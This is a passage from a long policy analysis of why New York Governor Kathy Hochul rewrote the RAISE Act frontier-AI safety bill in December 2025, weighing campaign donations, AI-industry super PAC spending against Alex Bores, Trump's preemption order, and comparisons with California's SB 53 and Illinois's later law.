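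None of the large party donors that reporters named in July 2026 develops frontier models. Airbnb gave the housekeeping account $270,000, DoorDash $250,000 and Verizon $200,000. A hospital lobby gave $1.5 million. These donors have plenty of other business with the state. But the reporters named only a few donors, and most of these gifts came months after the signing. A study of who gave the $6.5 million that the party raised between July 2025 and January 2026 would be a much better test of the critics' account.

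### Money that donors might give later

A critic could also argue that the gifts Hochul had already received mattered less than those she could still receive. Seven of the fourteen donors who probably supported the bill had given her campaign the $18,000 maximum, so they could give it nothing more before the election. None of the Google, Microsoft or OpenAI executives on LittleSis's list had reached that limit. If Hochul was thinking about her next fundraiser, she had more to gain from these executives, who had given little so far.

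This is plausible but hard to test, because almost any small donor might become a large one. The bill's supporters could also have given more through the party. They turned out to have a great deal of money the following year, when super PACs that favored AI safety spent $19 million to help Bores in his congressional primary, according to Fortune (2026). Hochul could not have known this in December 2025, when Leading the Future was the richest known group.

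Later donations give little evidence that the AI industry rewarded Hochul for the rewrite. No leading AI company appears among the major donors that BTPM and Roy describe in the July 2026 filings, and the rise in party money is normal in an election year. But a grateful donor may wait years to give, and an AI investor who was pleased with the rewrite could still do so. Terry and Kim Pegula, who own the Buffalo Bills, each gave Hochul's campaign $18,000 in 2026, and Terry Pegula gave the state party $138,600. BTPM reports that these were the couple's first contributions to her since 2022, when she steered $600 million of state money toward a new stadium for the team.

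### The records Hochul did not release

These explanations would be easier for outsiders to judge if they knew who had hosted Hochul's fundraisers and whom she had met. *As She Raises Millions, Hochul Isn't Saying Who She's Meeting With* (Bragg, 2026) reports that, as of January 2026, the latest schedules her office had released covered September 2024. They therefore showed no meetings on the RAISE Act. That month's schedule also listed 48 "private events" without identifying which were fundraisers.

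Hochul's office also refused to release her working calendar, even in redacted form, arguing that it was subject to change and contained private information and confidential legal communications. Bragg points out that the office had released redacted calendars for other officials and had given a reporter almost three years of Lieutenant Governor Antonio Delgado's calendar, although the reporter had asked for only one year. Delgado was running against Hochul when the article appeared.

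Early in 2026 Hochul declined to join the state's matching program, which adds public money to small private donations. Her campaign said the state could spend the money on making life more affordable. By staying out, she gave up millions of dollars but also avoided a disclosure rule. Bragg and Garber report that candidates in the program must tell the Public Campaign Finance Board the date, place and hosts of every fundraiser and which contributions came from it. Journalists could then have requested those records. When asked whether she had wanted to avoid this, her campaign repeated its statement about saving taxpayers' money.

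Her refusal fits a general reluctance to reveal who raises money for her, but it is weak evidence of a motive tied to the RAISE Act. She made the decision after signing the bill, and joining the program in 2026 might not have required her to hand over records from the previous fall. She also already had $20 million in the bank, so she needed public money less than most candidates do.

Hochul still has to disclose any host who pays for part of an event, because the payment counts as a donation. In the January filing, Bragg found several such hosts, including the betting company FanDuel and two lobbyists. He does not mention Bores, Conway or Samuels. The public knows about their fundraising mainly because the Times reported on it, so there may have been other events with technology donors that nobody reported.

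### Whether she waited for the money

Some of Dayen's sources suggested that Hochul waited so long to act on the bill in order to collect as much as possible from both sides. The delay left time for both fundraisers, and the timing was her choice, since in practice she decides when a bill reaches her. On 9 December the RAISE Act was one of five bills from the 2025 session that she had not yet requested, according to *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*.

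But New York governors usually leave controversial bills until the end of the year. Hochul still had 161 bills on her desk that day, and she also waited until 19 December to veto the health-data privacy bill. Until late September, she had good reason to wait and see what California would do. Her redline came about ten weeks after Newsom's signature, which is not long for a contested bill.

Showing that Hochul delayed for money would require evidence that she had been ready to decide earlier, such as a finished redline from October or a message about fundraising dates. Dayen's sources, at least as he reports them, offered no such evidence. They may be right about the delay's effect but wrong about her intention, since a long delay encourages both sides to keep giving whether or not the governor planned it.

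### Access and decisions

Political scientists have found better evidence that donations buy meetings than is available in most disputes of this kind. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a political organization that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. All the proposed attendees had donated to campaigns. The organization told 64 randomly chosen offices that the attendees were local donors and told the other 127 only that they were local constituents.

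When offices knew the visitors were donors, 12.5% arranged for them to meet the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% when offices thought they were ordinary constituents. Because chance alone decided which offices learned about the donations, the difference cannot be due to donors being better connected or more persuasive. However, these percentages represent only eight offices that arranged such meetings for donors and three that did so for ordinary constituents.

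The experiment measured who got a meeting, not how anyone voted afterward. Both sides of the debate over the RAISE Act had access to Hochul. Bores sponsored the bill and Samuels already knew Hochul's staff from Empire AI, so neither needed to hold a fundraiser to get a hearing. The donations probably made more difference for their guests, such as AI researchers with no other connection to Albany and investors from San Francisco.

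Access could still have affected the result if one group used it better. The researchers had to persuade Hochul to accept an unfamiliar bill on which the experts disagreed, while Samuels could offer her a text that another Democratic governor had already signed and that the companies could accept. After listening to both, she might well have found Samuels's request easier to grant. In that case the San Francisco donors would have gained from meeting her, even though they seem to have given less.

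### Broadway's tax credit

Hochul's dealings with Broadway fit the critics' view of her better. LittleSis, citing a January 2026 report by New York Focus, says that she raised more than $243,000 from Broadway producers and then proposed adding $150 million to a tax credit for theater productions in New York City. The proposed increase is more than 600 times the producers' donations. The Bores event raised almost exactly as much as the producers gave, but Hochul's redline then deleted the bill that his guests had probably hoped she would sign.

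The order of events does not prove that the producers bought the tax credit. The program already existed, theaters bring tourists to the city, and Hochul might have wanted to expand it anyway. Many real estate developers and hedge fund managers also gave to her, and some of them surely wanted things they did not get.

But a difference between the two cases may explain the results. The producers all wanted much the same thing, and nobody with comparable money campaigned against it. The cost fell on taxpayers in general, few of whom would notice. Hochul could not please one group of donors on the RAISE Act without disappointing another. Donations are a weaker guide to what a politician will do when both sides give, and here they may have left her freer to act on her own views or on her fear of what the losing side might spend against her.

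## The 2026 governor's race and the threat of industry spending

Donations to Hochul's campaign were capped, but a super PAC could spend unlimited amounts against her. In the week of her redline, the AI industry super PAC Leading the Future launched its first ad against Bores, more than six months before his congressional primary. Bores thought the ad's real audience was Hochul, who was up for election in eleven months.

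### The race Hochul expected

Hochul had some reason to be nervous about re-election. She won in 2022 with 53.1% of the vote, in the closest race for governor since 1994, according to *2026 New York gubernatorial election*. She led her Republican opponent, Lee Zeldin, by 14 points that August but beat him by only six, according to Siena Research Institute's *Siena Poll Of Likely New York State Voters*.

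In June 2025 Hochul's lieutenant governor, Antonio Delgado, entered the Democratic primary against her. He promised a grassroots campaign against the party establishment, and his campaign expected $3.5 million in public matching funds, according to City & State's *Hochul, Delgado tout fundraising totals*. Hochul expected her Republican opponent to be Elise Stefanik, a member of Congress. Bruce Blakeman, the executive of Nassau County on Long Island, joined the Republican race in December.

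Siena University pollsters interviewed voters from 8 to 12 December, the week of the redline. Siena Research Institute's *Hochul Holds 19-Point Lead Over Stefanik & Leads Blakeman by 25 Points* (2025) also put her ahead of Delgado among Democrats, by 56% to 13%. But only 37% of voters said they would re-elect her, while 50% wanted someone else, so many New Yorkers were dissatisfied with Hochul but did not prefer any of her opponents.

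Hochul also had far more money, reporting $20 million on hand in January 2026 against $1.1 million for Delgado and $1.2 million for Blakeman, according to City & State. Even if her lead over Stefanik had shrunk by eight points, as her lead over Zeldin did, she would have won by 11 points.

Stefanik dropped out on 19 December, the day Hochul signed the RAISE Act, and President Trump endorsed Blakeman. Delgado ended his campaign in January, five months before the primary. Hochul therefore wrote her redline while she still expected a primary and a contest with Stefanik.

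The table shows Hochul's lead over the Republican candidate. It includes later polls from Siena Research Institute (2026) and its *Hochul Favorability & Approval Ratings Edge Up* (2026).

| Date | Opponent | Hochul's lead |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stefanik | 19 points (49–30) |
| December 2025 | Blakeman | 25 points (50–25) |
| February 2026 | Blakeman | 20 points (51–31) |
| March 2026 | Blakeman | 13 points (47–34) |
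| June 2026 | Blakeman | 20 points (52–32) |
| August 2026, likely voters | Blakeman | 10 points (49–39) |
| 3 November 2026, result | Blakeman | About 20 points |

Campbell (2026) reports in *Gov. Hochul won with a mandate from voters* that Hochul won by 1.2 million votes, tripling her 2022 margin. She raised her share of the vote in all 62 counties and won Blakeman's own county. Hochul credited her policies, but Christina Greer, a political scientist at Fordham University, asked whether New Yorkers had voted for Hochul or against Trump.

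### Leading the Future and its first target

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with promises of more than $100 million. It planned to start in New York and three other states where legislators were writing AI bills, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, had been chief of staff to Hochul's predecessor, Andrew Cuomo.

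By the end of 2025, the super PAC and its affiliates had raised $125 million and held $70 million in cash, NOTUS reports. The super PAC itself raised $50.3 million of this, almost all of it in donations of $12.5 million each from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

The group named Bores as its first target on 17 November, and the Tech Oversight Project (2025) congratulated him on it the same day. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) reports that an affiliate, Think Big, spent nearly $120,000 on the December advertisement, which attacked the RAISE Act, and another $326,000 on a second one in January.

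The second advertisement, about immigration, accused Bores of profiting from technology that his former employer, Palantir, supplied to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a damaging charge in a Democratic district. Bores says he never worked on the ICE contract and left the company because of it. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was among Leading the Future's backers. Explaining the choice of subject, Vlasto said the group would run whatever campaign was "most effective".

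Such a group cannot afford to defeat everyone who proposes an AI law, but if its attacks visibly hurt one sponsor, other legislators may decide that their own bills are not worth the risk. Adam Billen of Encode AI, which advocates for regulation, believed this was the plan. He thought the first advertisement showed politicians what would offend the group and the second showed them how it would respond.

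Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group Chamber of Progress had opposed the RAISE Act, also described the strategy as partly "sending a signal to other politicians". He was speaking about AI super PACs on both sides, in an interview for *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Deterrence was probably one of the group's aims, since people on opposite sides of the debate agree on this point. Vlasto himself said he wanted to present Bores as an "outlier" from a sensible bipartisan majority.

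Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC for which Vlasto was also the spokesman, had used the same strategy in 2024 against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, who then lost his seat. Brown might have lost anyway, because Trump carried Ohio that year, but Billen thought the defeat had frightened Democrats away from the issue. The campaign against Bores worried some legislators too. Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat who works on technology bills, said that she and her colleagues in other states were watching his race and were "all pretty nervous".

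### A message to the governor

The claim that the campaign frightened Hochul comes mainly from one anonymous source, who had read the redline and told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." The source was guessing and did not claim to have heard this from Hochul or her staff.

Bores told Rolling Stone that he had seen Leading the Future's attack on him as "a message to the governor", Fox News reports. He said the group wanted her to fear that "they might target her next". He later told West Side Rag that the advertisements were "really targeted at Gov. Kathy Hochul" and that the group decided to make an example of him after she signed the RAISE Act. That order of events is wrong, because Leading the Future had named him as its target a month before she signed.

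The December advertisement gives his interpretation some support. It showed a New York Times story about the fundraiser he had co-hosted for Hochul, then a picture of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive and effective altruism donor imprisoned for fraud, and then the question of whether such people should be "shaping AI safety for our kids". When it ran, Hochul had to decide within days, and the primary was not until June.

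But Vlasto had another reason to use the fundraiser, because he wanted voters to associate Bores with effective altruism. The early date is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the group spent almost three times as much on its January advertisement, which ran after Hochul had signed the bill and still five months before the primary. The group evidently thought early advertising against Bores was worthwhile in itself.

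Even if the group meant to warn Hochul, nobody has produced direct evidence that the warning changed her decision. There is no known threat against her, and no member of her staff has described her as worried. She complained about differing state rules in September, two months before the group named Bores. The advertisement came out in the same week as the redline, probably too late to prompt a complete rewrite of the bill, though the November announcement was early enough to have done so.

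Hochul then made concessions to the bill's sponsors, which also fits poorly with the idea that she acted out of fear of industry spending. Leading the Future objected to separate state AI laws in general, so a veto would have been the safest way to please it.

### What the group could have done to Hochul

If Leading the Future had spent $10 million against Hochul, the amount Bores said it had committed against him, she could have answered from her own $20 million, and the state Democratic Party could have helped. Voters also knew her much better than they knew Bores. Only 16% had no opinion of her in Siena's December poll, so advertisements would have had less influence on how voters saw her.

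The group eventually spent about $8 million on Bores's race, in one of New York's 26 congressional districts. Matching that in every district would have cost about $208 million, more than the group had raised. A statewide campaign would have cost less than that, because a television advertisement aimed at Manhattan also reaches millions of people outside it. But a governor's race would still have been much harder to dominate than a congressional primary.

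The group could have hurt Hochul most by helping Blakeman, who had less money than she did. Ten million dollars was about eight times what he had in January, and 70% of voters had no opinion of him in December. The ads would not have needed to mention AI, as the attack over ICE showed. They could have focused on the cost of living, since more voters expected Hochul to fail at making New York affordable than to succeed.

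Attacking Hochul would also have been risky for the group. She was likely to win, and would then have had four more years to sign or veto AI bills. In the primary, the group's only alternative was Delgado, who had given no obvious sign of being friendlier to the industry. In the general election, it would have had to help Blakeman, a Republican, in a state where Trump was unpopular. Hochul spent much of her campaign linking Blakeman to Trump, and money from Trump's donors would have made that easier.

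Route Fifty rightly noted in December that "unhappy tech billionaires" could turn on the governor. They were unlikely to defeat her, but they could have forced her to spend money and answer attacks she would rather have avoided. The billionaires' spending could also have hurt other Democrats. Hochul was raising millions for the state party, partly for competitive House races, where a few million dollars might matter more than in her own race. But nobody involved has cited this as a reason for the redline.

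A politician may also give in to a weak threat if doing so would hurt her little politically. How much weakening the bill hurt Hochul depends on how much voters cared about the parts she removed.

### What voters wanted

The 84% support for the bill in Beacon Research's poll may partly reflect how the firm described it. Shelter does not say who paid for the survey or give the exact question. He describes the bill as requiring companies to test for dangers such as disruption of the power grid and to add "reasonable safeguards" where they find serious threats. If voters heard a similar description, with no mention of costs or objections, high support would be unsurprising. Shelter's firm had also worked for years for the Assembly Democrats' campaign committee, and those Democrats are Bores's colleagues.

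The poll's overall support figure of 84% is also hard to reconcile with its racial breakdown, which shows support at 90% among white voters, 97% among Black voters and 79% among Hispanic voters. If white and Black voters made up about three quarters of the sample, support among everyone else would have had to average about 62%. That is possible only if voters outside these three groups were much less supportive. Any error would not turn majority support into opposition, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

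Shelter also reports that 64% of voters would be more likely to support a candidate who backed the RAISE Act, and 4% less likely. This is weak evidence of how people would vote, because someone who has just heard about a popular bill can easily say it would affect their choice and then vote based on rents, crime or Trump.

Independent polls suggest a more divided public, though they covered AI in general rather than the bill. In a March 2026 survey of 810 New York residents, 43% thought AI's disadvantages were too great, 37% thought its advantages outweighed them, and 19% did not know, according to Siena Research Institute's *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI* (2026). The margin of error was 3.6 points. These results are consistent with strong support for safety rules, because a person who likes AI may still want companies to test it.

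AI also mattered less to voters than most other issues. Rogelberg cites a national survey by Blue Rose Research in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues by importance, even after rising faster than any other, so it probably ranked even lower when Hochul was deciding on the bill. Siena's December release covered childcare, bus fares, tariffs and immigration raids, but not AI.

Neither of Hochul's main opponents appears to have made AI regulation an issue. City & State's *2026 New York gubernatorial election* records that Delgado campaigned on "bold, transformational change", while Blakeman attacked Hochul over utility costs and, in the last week, promised to end New York City's congestion charge. Blakeman used AI to make a video of Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, gardening and riding bicycles together, but the video was about the cost of living, according to 404 Media's *The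 Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video*. Hochul advertised her pause on data centers, a measure she took after the RAISE Act was settled.

Public opinion therefore gave Hochul a better reason to sign some version of the bill than to keep every clause. An opponent could easily have explained a veto in an advertisement, but not a change from a spending threshold to a revenue threshold. By signing a weaker law under the same name, she could claim credit with voters who wanted AI safety rules and give the industry less reason to attack her. This would have been sensible politics whether or not she feared Leading the Future, and even if she sincerely preferred California's text.

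### The Bores primary

The threat of industry spending had its first real test in New York on 23 June 2026, when Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against Bores, while super PACs that favored AI safety had spent $19 million supporting him. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five advertisements in one commercial break during a televised debate were about Bores.

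Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but the winner, Lasher, was no friendlier to the group's aims. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a pause on building data centers. After winning with 39% of the vote, he pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores and told both groups of AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Hochul attended a watch party with him that night, so by then she was willing to appear beside a supporter of AI regulation.

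The effect of the attacks on Bores is unclear. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future entered the race, and that a backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin's organization supports AI regulation, and the $19 million spent supporting Bores could explain much of his rise. But the $8 million spent against him doesn't clearly explain his defeat either. According to Rogelberg, Lasher was already the favorite. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg also gave $10 million to support Lasher.

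A week before the vote, Bores (2026) wrote that the race would help decide whether having a say over AI would mean "political destruction". The result did not settle the question. Bores lost, but another supporter of the RAISE Act won, and other politicians learned that a candidate who angered one part of the AI industry could attract even more money from another.

Hochul could not have known any of this when she sent her redline. Public First, the main group on the other side, had launched in mid-November, and Anthropic did not announce its $20 million donation to it until February 2026. In December 2025, a governor looking at AI money in politics would have seen more than $100 million promised by the industry's side, the recent defeat of Sherrod Brown, and no rival group of similar size. She could reasonably have feared a stronger opponent than Leading the Future turned out to be. But she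 also had $20 million and a 19-point lead, and could just as reasonably have decided that the group was a threat to Bores and not to her.

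## Trump, Newsom and the position of national Democrats

While Hochul was deciding on the RAISE Act, President Trump was trying to stop states from regulating AI. This gave her a reason to sign some version of the bill, because Trump was unpopular in New York and a Democratic governor could gain by opposing him. But Trump also presented state AI laws as a handicap in a race with China, and Hochul had spoken of the same race. She needed a law that would look like resistance to Trump without seeming hostile to one of the country's leading industries, and Newsom had signed such a law in September.

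### Trump's order and Hochul's redline

In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress for a temporary moratorium on certain state AI laws, and Congress declined, as Mondaq's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* recounts. Republicans tried again in November, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), but failed to get a moratorium into the annual defense bill. Trump then turned to an executive order, which can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law.

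The main events of December 2025 were these:

- **Monday 8 December:** Trump posts that he will sign a "ONE RULE" order on AI that week. Hochul calls up the RAISE Act for a decision, according to Route Fifty, and tells reporters that she doesn't want Washington to limit the states.
- **Tuesday 9 December:** Hochul sends the sponsors her redline.
- **Thursday 11 December:** Trump signs the order. Hochul signs two other AI laws.
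- **Friday 19 December:** Hochul signs the RAISE Act, having agreed the amendments.

Trump ordered the attorney general to create, within 30 days, a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws (Federal Register, 2025). He also threatened states with funding cuts (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*, 2025). The Justice Department announced the task force on 9 January 2026 (Mondaq).

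Axios and Dayen both date Hochul's redline to the Tuesday, two days before Trump signed the order, so the signing cannot have caused it. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) suggested that New York might already have changed its plans because of the order, but it dated Hochul's action to 11 December.

She could still have been reacting to the prospect of an order. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says He'll Sign Executive Order Curbing State AI Rules* (2025) notes that its reporters had seen a draft in November that included the lawsuits and the funding threat, so her staff had weeks to think about it. WSHU also reports that Hochul acknowledged the order was now part of her decision-making. The station seems to place this in her remarks of 8 December, the day before the redline, but it doesn't quote her acknowledgement or explain in which direction the order influenced her.

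Hochul's actions from 11 December on do not suggest that she was afraid of the order. That day she signed two laws, one requiring advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers and the other requiring heirs' consent for commercial use of a dead person's likeness. She said the legislation would have "national impact", according to Beecher Local's *Hochul weighs AI regulations as Trump sets federal rules* (2025). These were small laws, but over the next eight days she also agreed to make her version of the RAISE Act stricter.

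The order may even have made it harder for her to veto the bill. A veto a week after Trump's announcement would have looked like obedience to him, and the sponsors were encouraging New Yorkers to see it that way. In *Trump's Reckless Ban on State AI Safeguards Puts Americans' Safety at Risk* (2025), Gounardes said the order benefited "nobody except Big Tech billionaires" and presented his own bill as the answer to Republican inaction. Nobody involved in the negotiations has said that the order helped break the stalemate. If it did influence Hochul, it better explains why she signed the bill than why she weakened it.

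### Whether a milder law was a safer one

Copying California's law might have given New York some legal protection. NewsNation's *Trump signs order to fight state AI laws* reports that Trump's policy was a "minimally burdensome" national framework, and that his AI adviser, David Sacks, said the order would help the administration resist the "most onerous and excessive" state rules. A New York law much stricter than California's would have been an obvious first target. If the two laws matched, the Justice Department would have had to challenge both or explain why it was sparing one.

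That protection was probably weak. Trump complained in the Oval Office about companies having to seek approval from "California, New York and various other places", and Sacks singled out the same two states and Illinois. In January, the law firm Skadden wrote in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) that it expected the Commerce Department to class the RAISE Act as burdensome. Skadden had already taken the new oversight office into account, so it did not think the compromise would satisfy the administration. Hochul never publicly defended the rewrite as a way to avoid a lawsuit.

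### Newsom's veto and Newsom's law

Newsom had faced a similar choice a year before Hochul. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state board to oversee them. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected to choosing which models to regulate by their cost and the computing used to train them. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give people "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. But he rejected the idea that states should leave AI regulation to the federal government, and wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

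Newsom then asked a group of academics for a report on how to regulate frontier AI, and signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto. The new law does little to address his main objection. It still identifies frontier models by the computing used to train them, and it requires less of small companies, however dangerous their models are. The larger change was that companies now mostly had to publish and report.

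SB 53 was also easier for other Democrats to support than SB 1047, which had raised concerns among several prominent California Democrats in Congress. The Hill reports that SB 53 got a better reception. Newsom showed his party that a governor could reject a strict safety bill, sign a milder one, and take credit for both safety and growth.

In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom's office praised "commonsense guardrails", blamed the federal government for failing to act, and offered the law as "a model for the nation to follow". In December Hochul's spokesperson used much the same language about New York. The similarity suggests that Hochul's office borrowed Newsom's political argument as well as the text of his law, though such phrases are common among Democrats.

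Hochul moved much faster than Newsom, who needed a veto, an expert report and a second bill to get from SB 1047 to SB 53. New York's chapter amendments let her replace a strict bill with a milder one in ten days. She could reasonably have relied on California's expert report instead of repeating its work, but she also avoided the public explanation that a veto message would have required.

Hochul and Newsom were rivals as well as allies. Newsom accused Trump of "running a con" with the executive order. In *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), his office also boasted that California's share of AI startup funding on one investment platform was far ahead of New York's 11%, and that California had 15.7% of the country's AI job postings in 2024, against New York's 5.8%. Hochul was trying to close that gap. A stricter law would have given Newsom another way to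 compare California favorably with New York, whether or not New York lost any jobs because of it.

Newsom later claimed New York's law as a success for California. In his *State of the State Address* (2026) on 8 January, he called SB 53 "a template for the nation" and said New York had "adopted our approach and made it their own". He told Axios that New York "backed into our model" and that Trump should adopt it too, according to an automated transcript in PolitiQuote's *New York backed into our model*. His remarks are a fair description of the law's text but poor evidence of Hochul's reasons, because Newsom had an interest in being the governor others follow. The Associated Press reported that he was eyeing a presidential run in 2028, in a story carried by PBS News as *California Gov. Newsom delivers his final State of the State address* (2026).

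Attributing similar ambitions to Hochul would be speculation. Her campaign for re-election as governor is enough to explain any interest she had in how the national party saw her.

### Pritzker's stricter law

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, also a Democrat, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It follows the same design as the laws in California and New York but also requires an annual audit by an independent firm, which neither of those laws does. The table uses details from Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

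| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fines | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Annual outside audits | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

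Illinois chose New York's 72-hour deadline and its fines over California's terms. The New York sponsors had won the shorter deadline and the fines in the ten days after the redline, so their bargaining probably influenced a second state's law. If Hochul had held to her first offer and the legislature had accepted it, both of the models available to Illinois would have had a 15-day deadline.

Pritzker was also harsher toward the industry's allies, saying that Congress and the president had failed to act because many of them were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation". Yet OpenAI and Anthropic supported his law, and Dougherty reports that Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. The Illinois House passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. The main industry complaint came from TechNet, a coalition of technology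 executives, whose representative warned that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

This is some evidence that Hochul could have asked for more without losing the leading developers. But Pritzker signed seven months later, after lawmakers had seen more of what AI could do. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, pointed to an attack on a water utility and to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too powerful a cyberweapon to release publicly. The bill Pritzker received also already followed the other states' template, so he never had to choose between that template and something much stricter.

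The audits also provide limited protection. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that an auditor checks whether a company is following its own safety framework. A company could pass and still release a dangerous model. Illinois did not adopt the kind of prohibition that Hochul had removed.

### Democrats who wanted more, and Democrats who would trade

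In California and New York, Democratic legislators wanted stricter rules than their governors would sign. Wiener, whose stronger bill Newsom had vetoed, called SB 53 a "light touch" law, according to the San Francisco Public Press. In New York, Bores and Gounardes wanted to go beyond SB 53. The difference may be partly because governors have to answer for a whole state's economy and negotiate with its employers.

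In Congress, the more important division was over whether to trade state laws for federal ones. On 4 June 2026, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft bill that would block certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the blocked laws would be those "targeting the development of AI models", which seems to include SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

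The bargain offered Trahan substantial requirements for large developers, which would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the leading developers would also have faced audits twice a year. House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it. So in mid-2026, a Democrat who supported federal rules stricter than New York's could still anger the party by offering to suspend state laws in exchange.

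Trahan kept working with Republicans. In July she cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. In September she and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately (*Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

### Did matching laws help the states resist Trump?

Supporters of aligning state laws thought Hochul had strengthened the states' position, because matching laws weakened Trump's complaint about a patchwork of rules and gave Congress a text to copy. Samuels told WSHU that "responsible Blue State governors" were "taking the reins".

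Dayen argued the opposite, that weakening the law in Albany might make Trump's effort "obsolete". The San Francisco Public Press similarly argued that lobbyists who had failed to get a single national standard got "something almost as good" in matching state laws.

Federal events in 2026 do not fit Dayen's prediction well. On 20 March, three months after Hochul signed, the White House urged Congress to stop states from regulating AI, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *White House provides AI policy framework* (2026). The June draft followed, and in September Senate negotiators were working on another bill that would override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). If the milder laws had given opponents of state regulation everything they wanted, they would have had less reason to keep trying to override state laws. But the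 White House also objected to many state AI laws on other subjects, so its continued efforts are only partly a test of what happened in New York.

The same events count against the hope that alignment would discourage preemption. Lawyers disagreed about whether the three matching laws formed a patchwork. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) described them as "essentially a national framework", while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, wrote of an "emerging patchwork". Supporters of preemption can point to the remaining differences, such as the reporting deadlines.

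Alignment did better as a source of ideas for Congress. The FRONTIER Act would require risk-management frameworks, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These are the main parts of the state laws, and the bill adds independent audits, as Illinois had done 17 days earlier. The resemblance shows that a Republican could sponsor rules of this kind, though it doesn't prove that the bill's sponsors copied the states. The center-right American Enterprise Institute also came to accept much of the approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for such a fast-changing technology.

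OpenAI's position shifted similarly. Caitlin Niedermeyer, from its global affairs team, told Illinois senators in April that the company still thought the federal government was best placed to lead on frontier safety, but that aligned laws in the three states could create a "de facto national direction of travel". Illinois lawmakers estimated that these states made up about 40% of the country's AI market.

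The September Senate draft went further than any of the three states. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, a power similar in purpose to the deployment prohibition that Hochul had removed from New York's bill. The draft shows that the idea was still being considered in Washington after her rewrite. It also suggests that the idea was less extreme than the bill's opponents had claimed, although a national regulator avoids the problem of one state deciding for the others.

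Dayen's argument is more persuasive if it is about bargaining power. In his *SB 53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom said that if Congress adopted standards that "maintain or exceed" California's protections, the state should align its law with them. The weaker a state's own law, the more easily Congress can meet such a condition. New York's enacted law gave Democrats less to trade in negotiations over preemption. If the state had kept the June bill, they could have demanded a prohibition on dangerous releases and much larger fines in return for giving it up.

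On the other hand, the June bill would have given Republicans a better example of the "onerous" state laws Trump complained about, and some Democrats who had disliked SB 1047 might have agreed with them. No one knows which effect would have been larger, because the June bill never took effect.

Meanwhile, the states kept enforcing their own rules. Axios predicted in April that companies would probably treat California's rules as a national standard despite the White House (*California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules*, 2026). On 15 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Two days later, New York's attorney general announced her unit to enforce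 the RAISE Act.

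## Hochul's stricter AI policy in 2026 and what it shows about 2025

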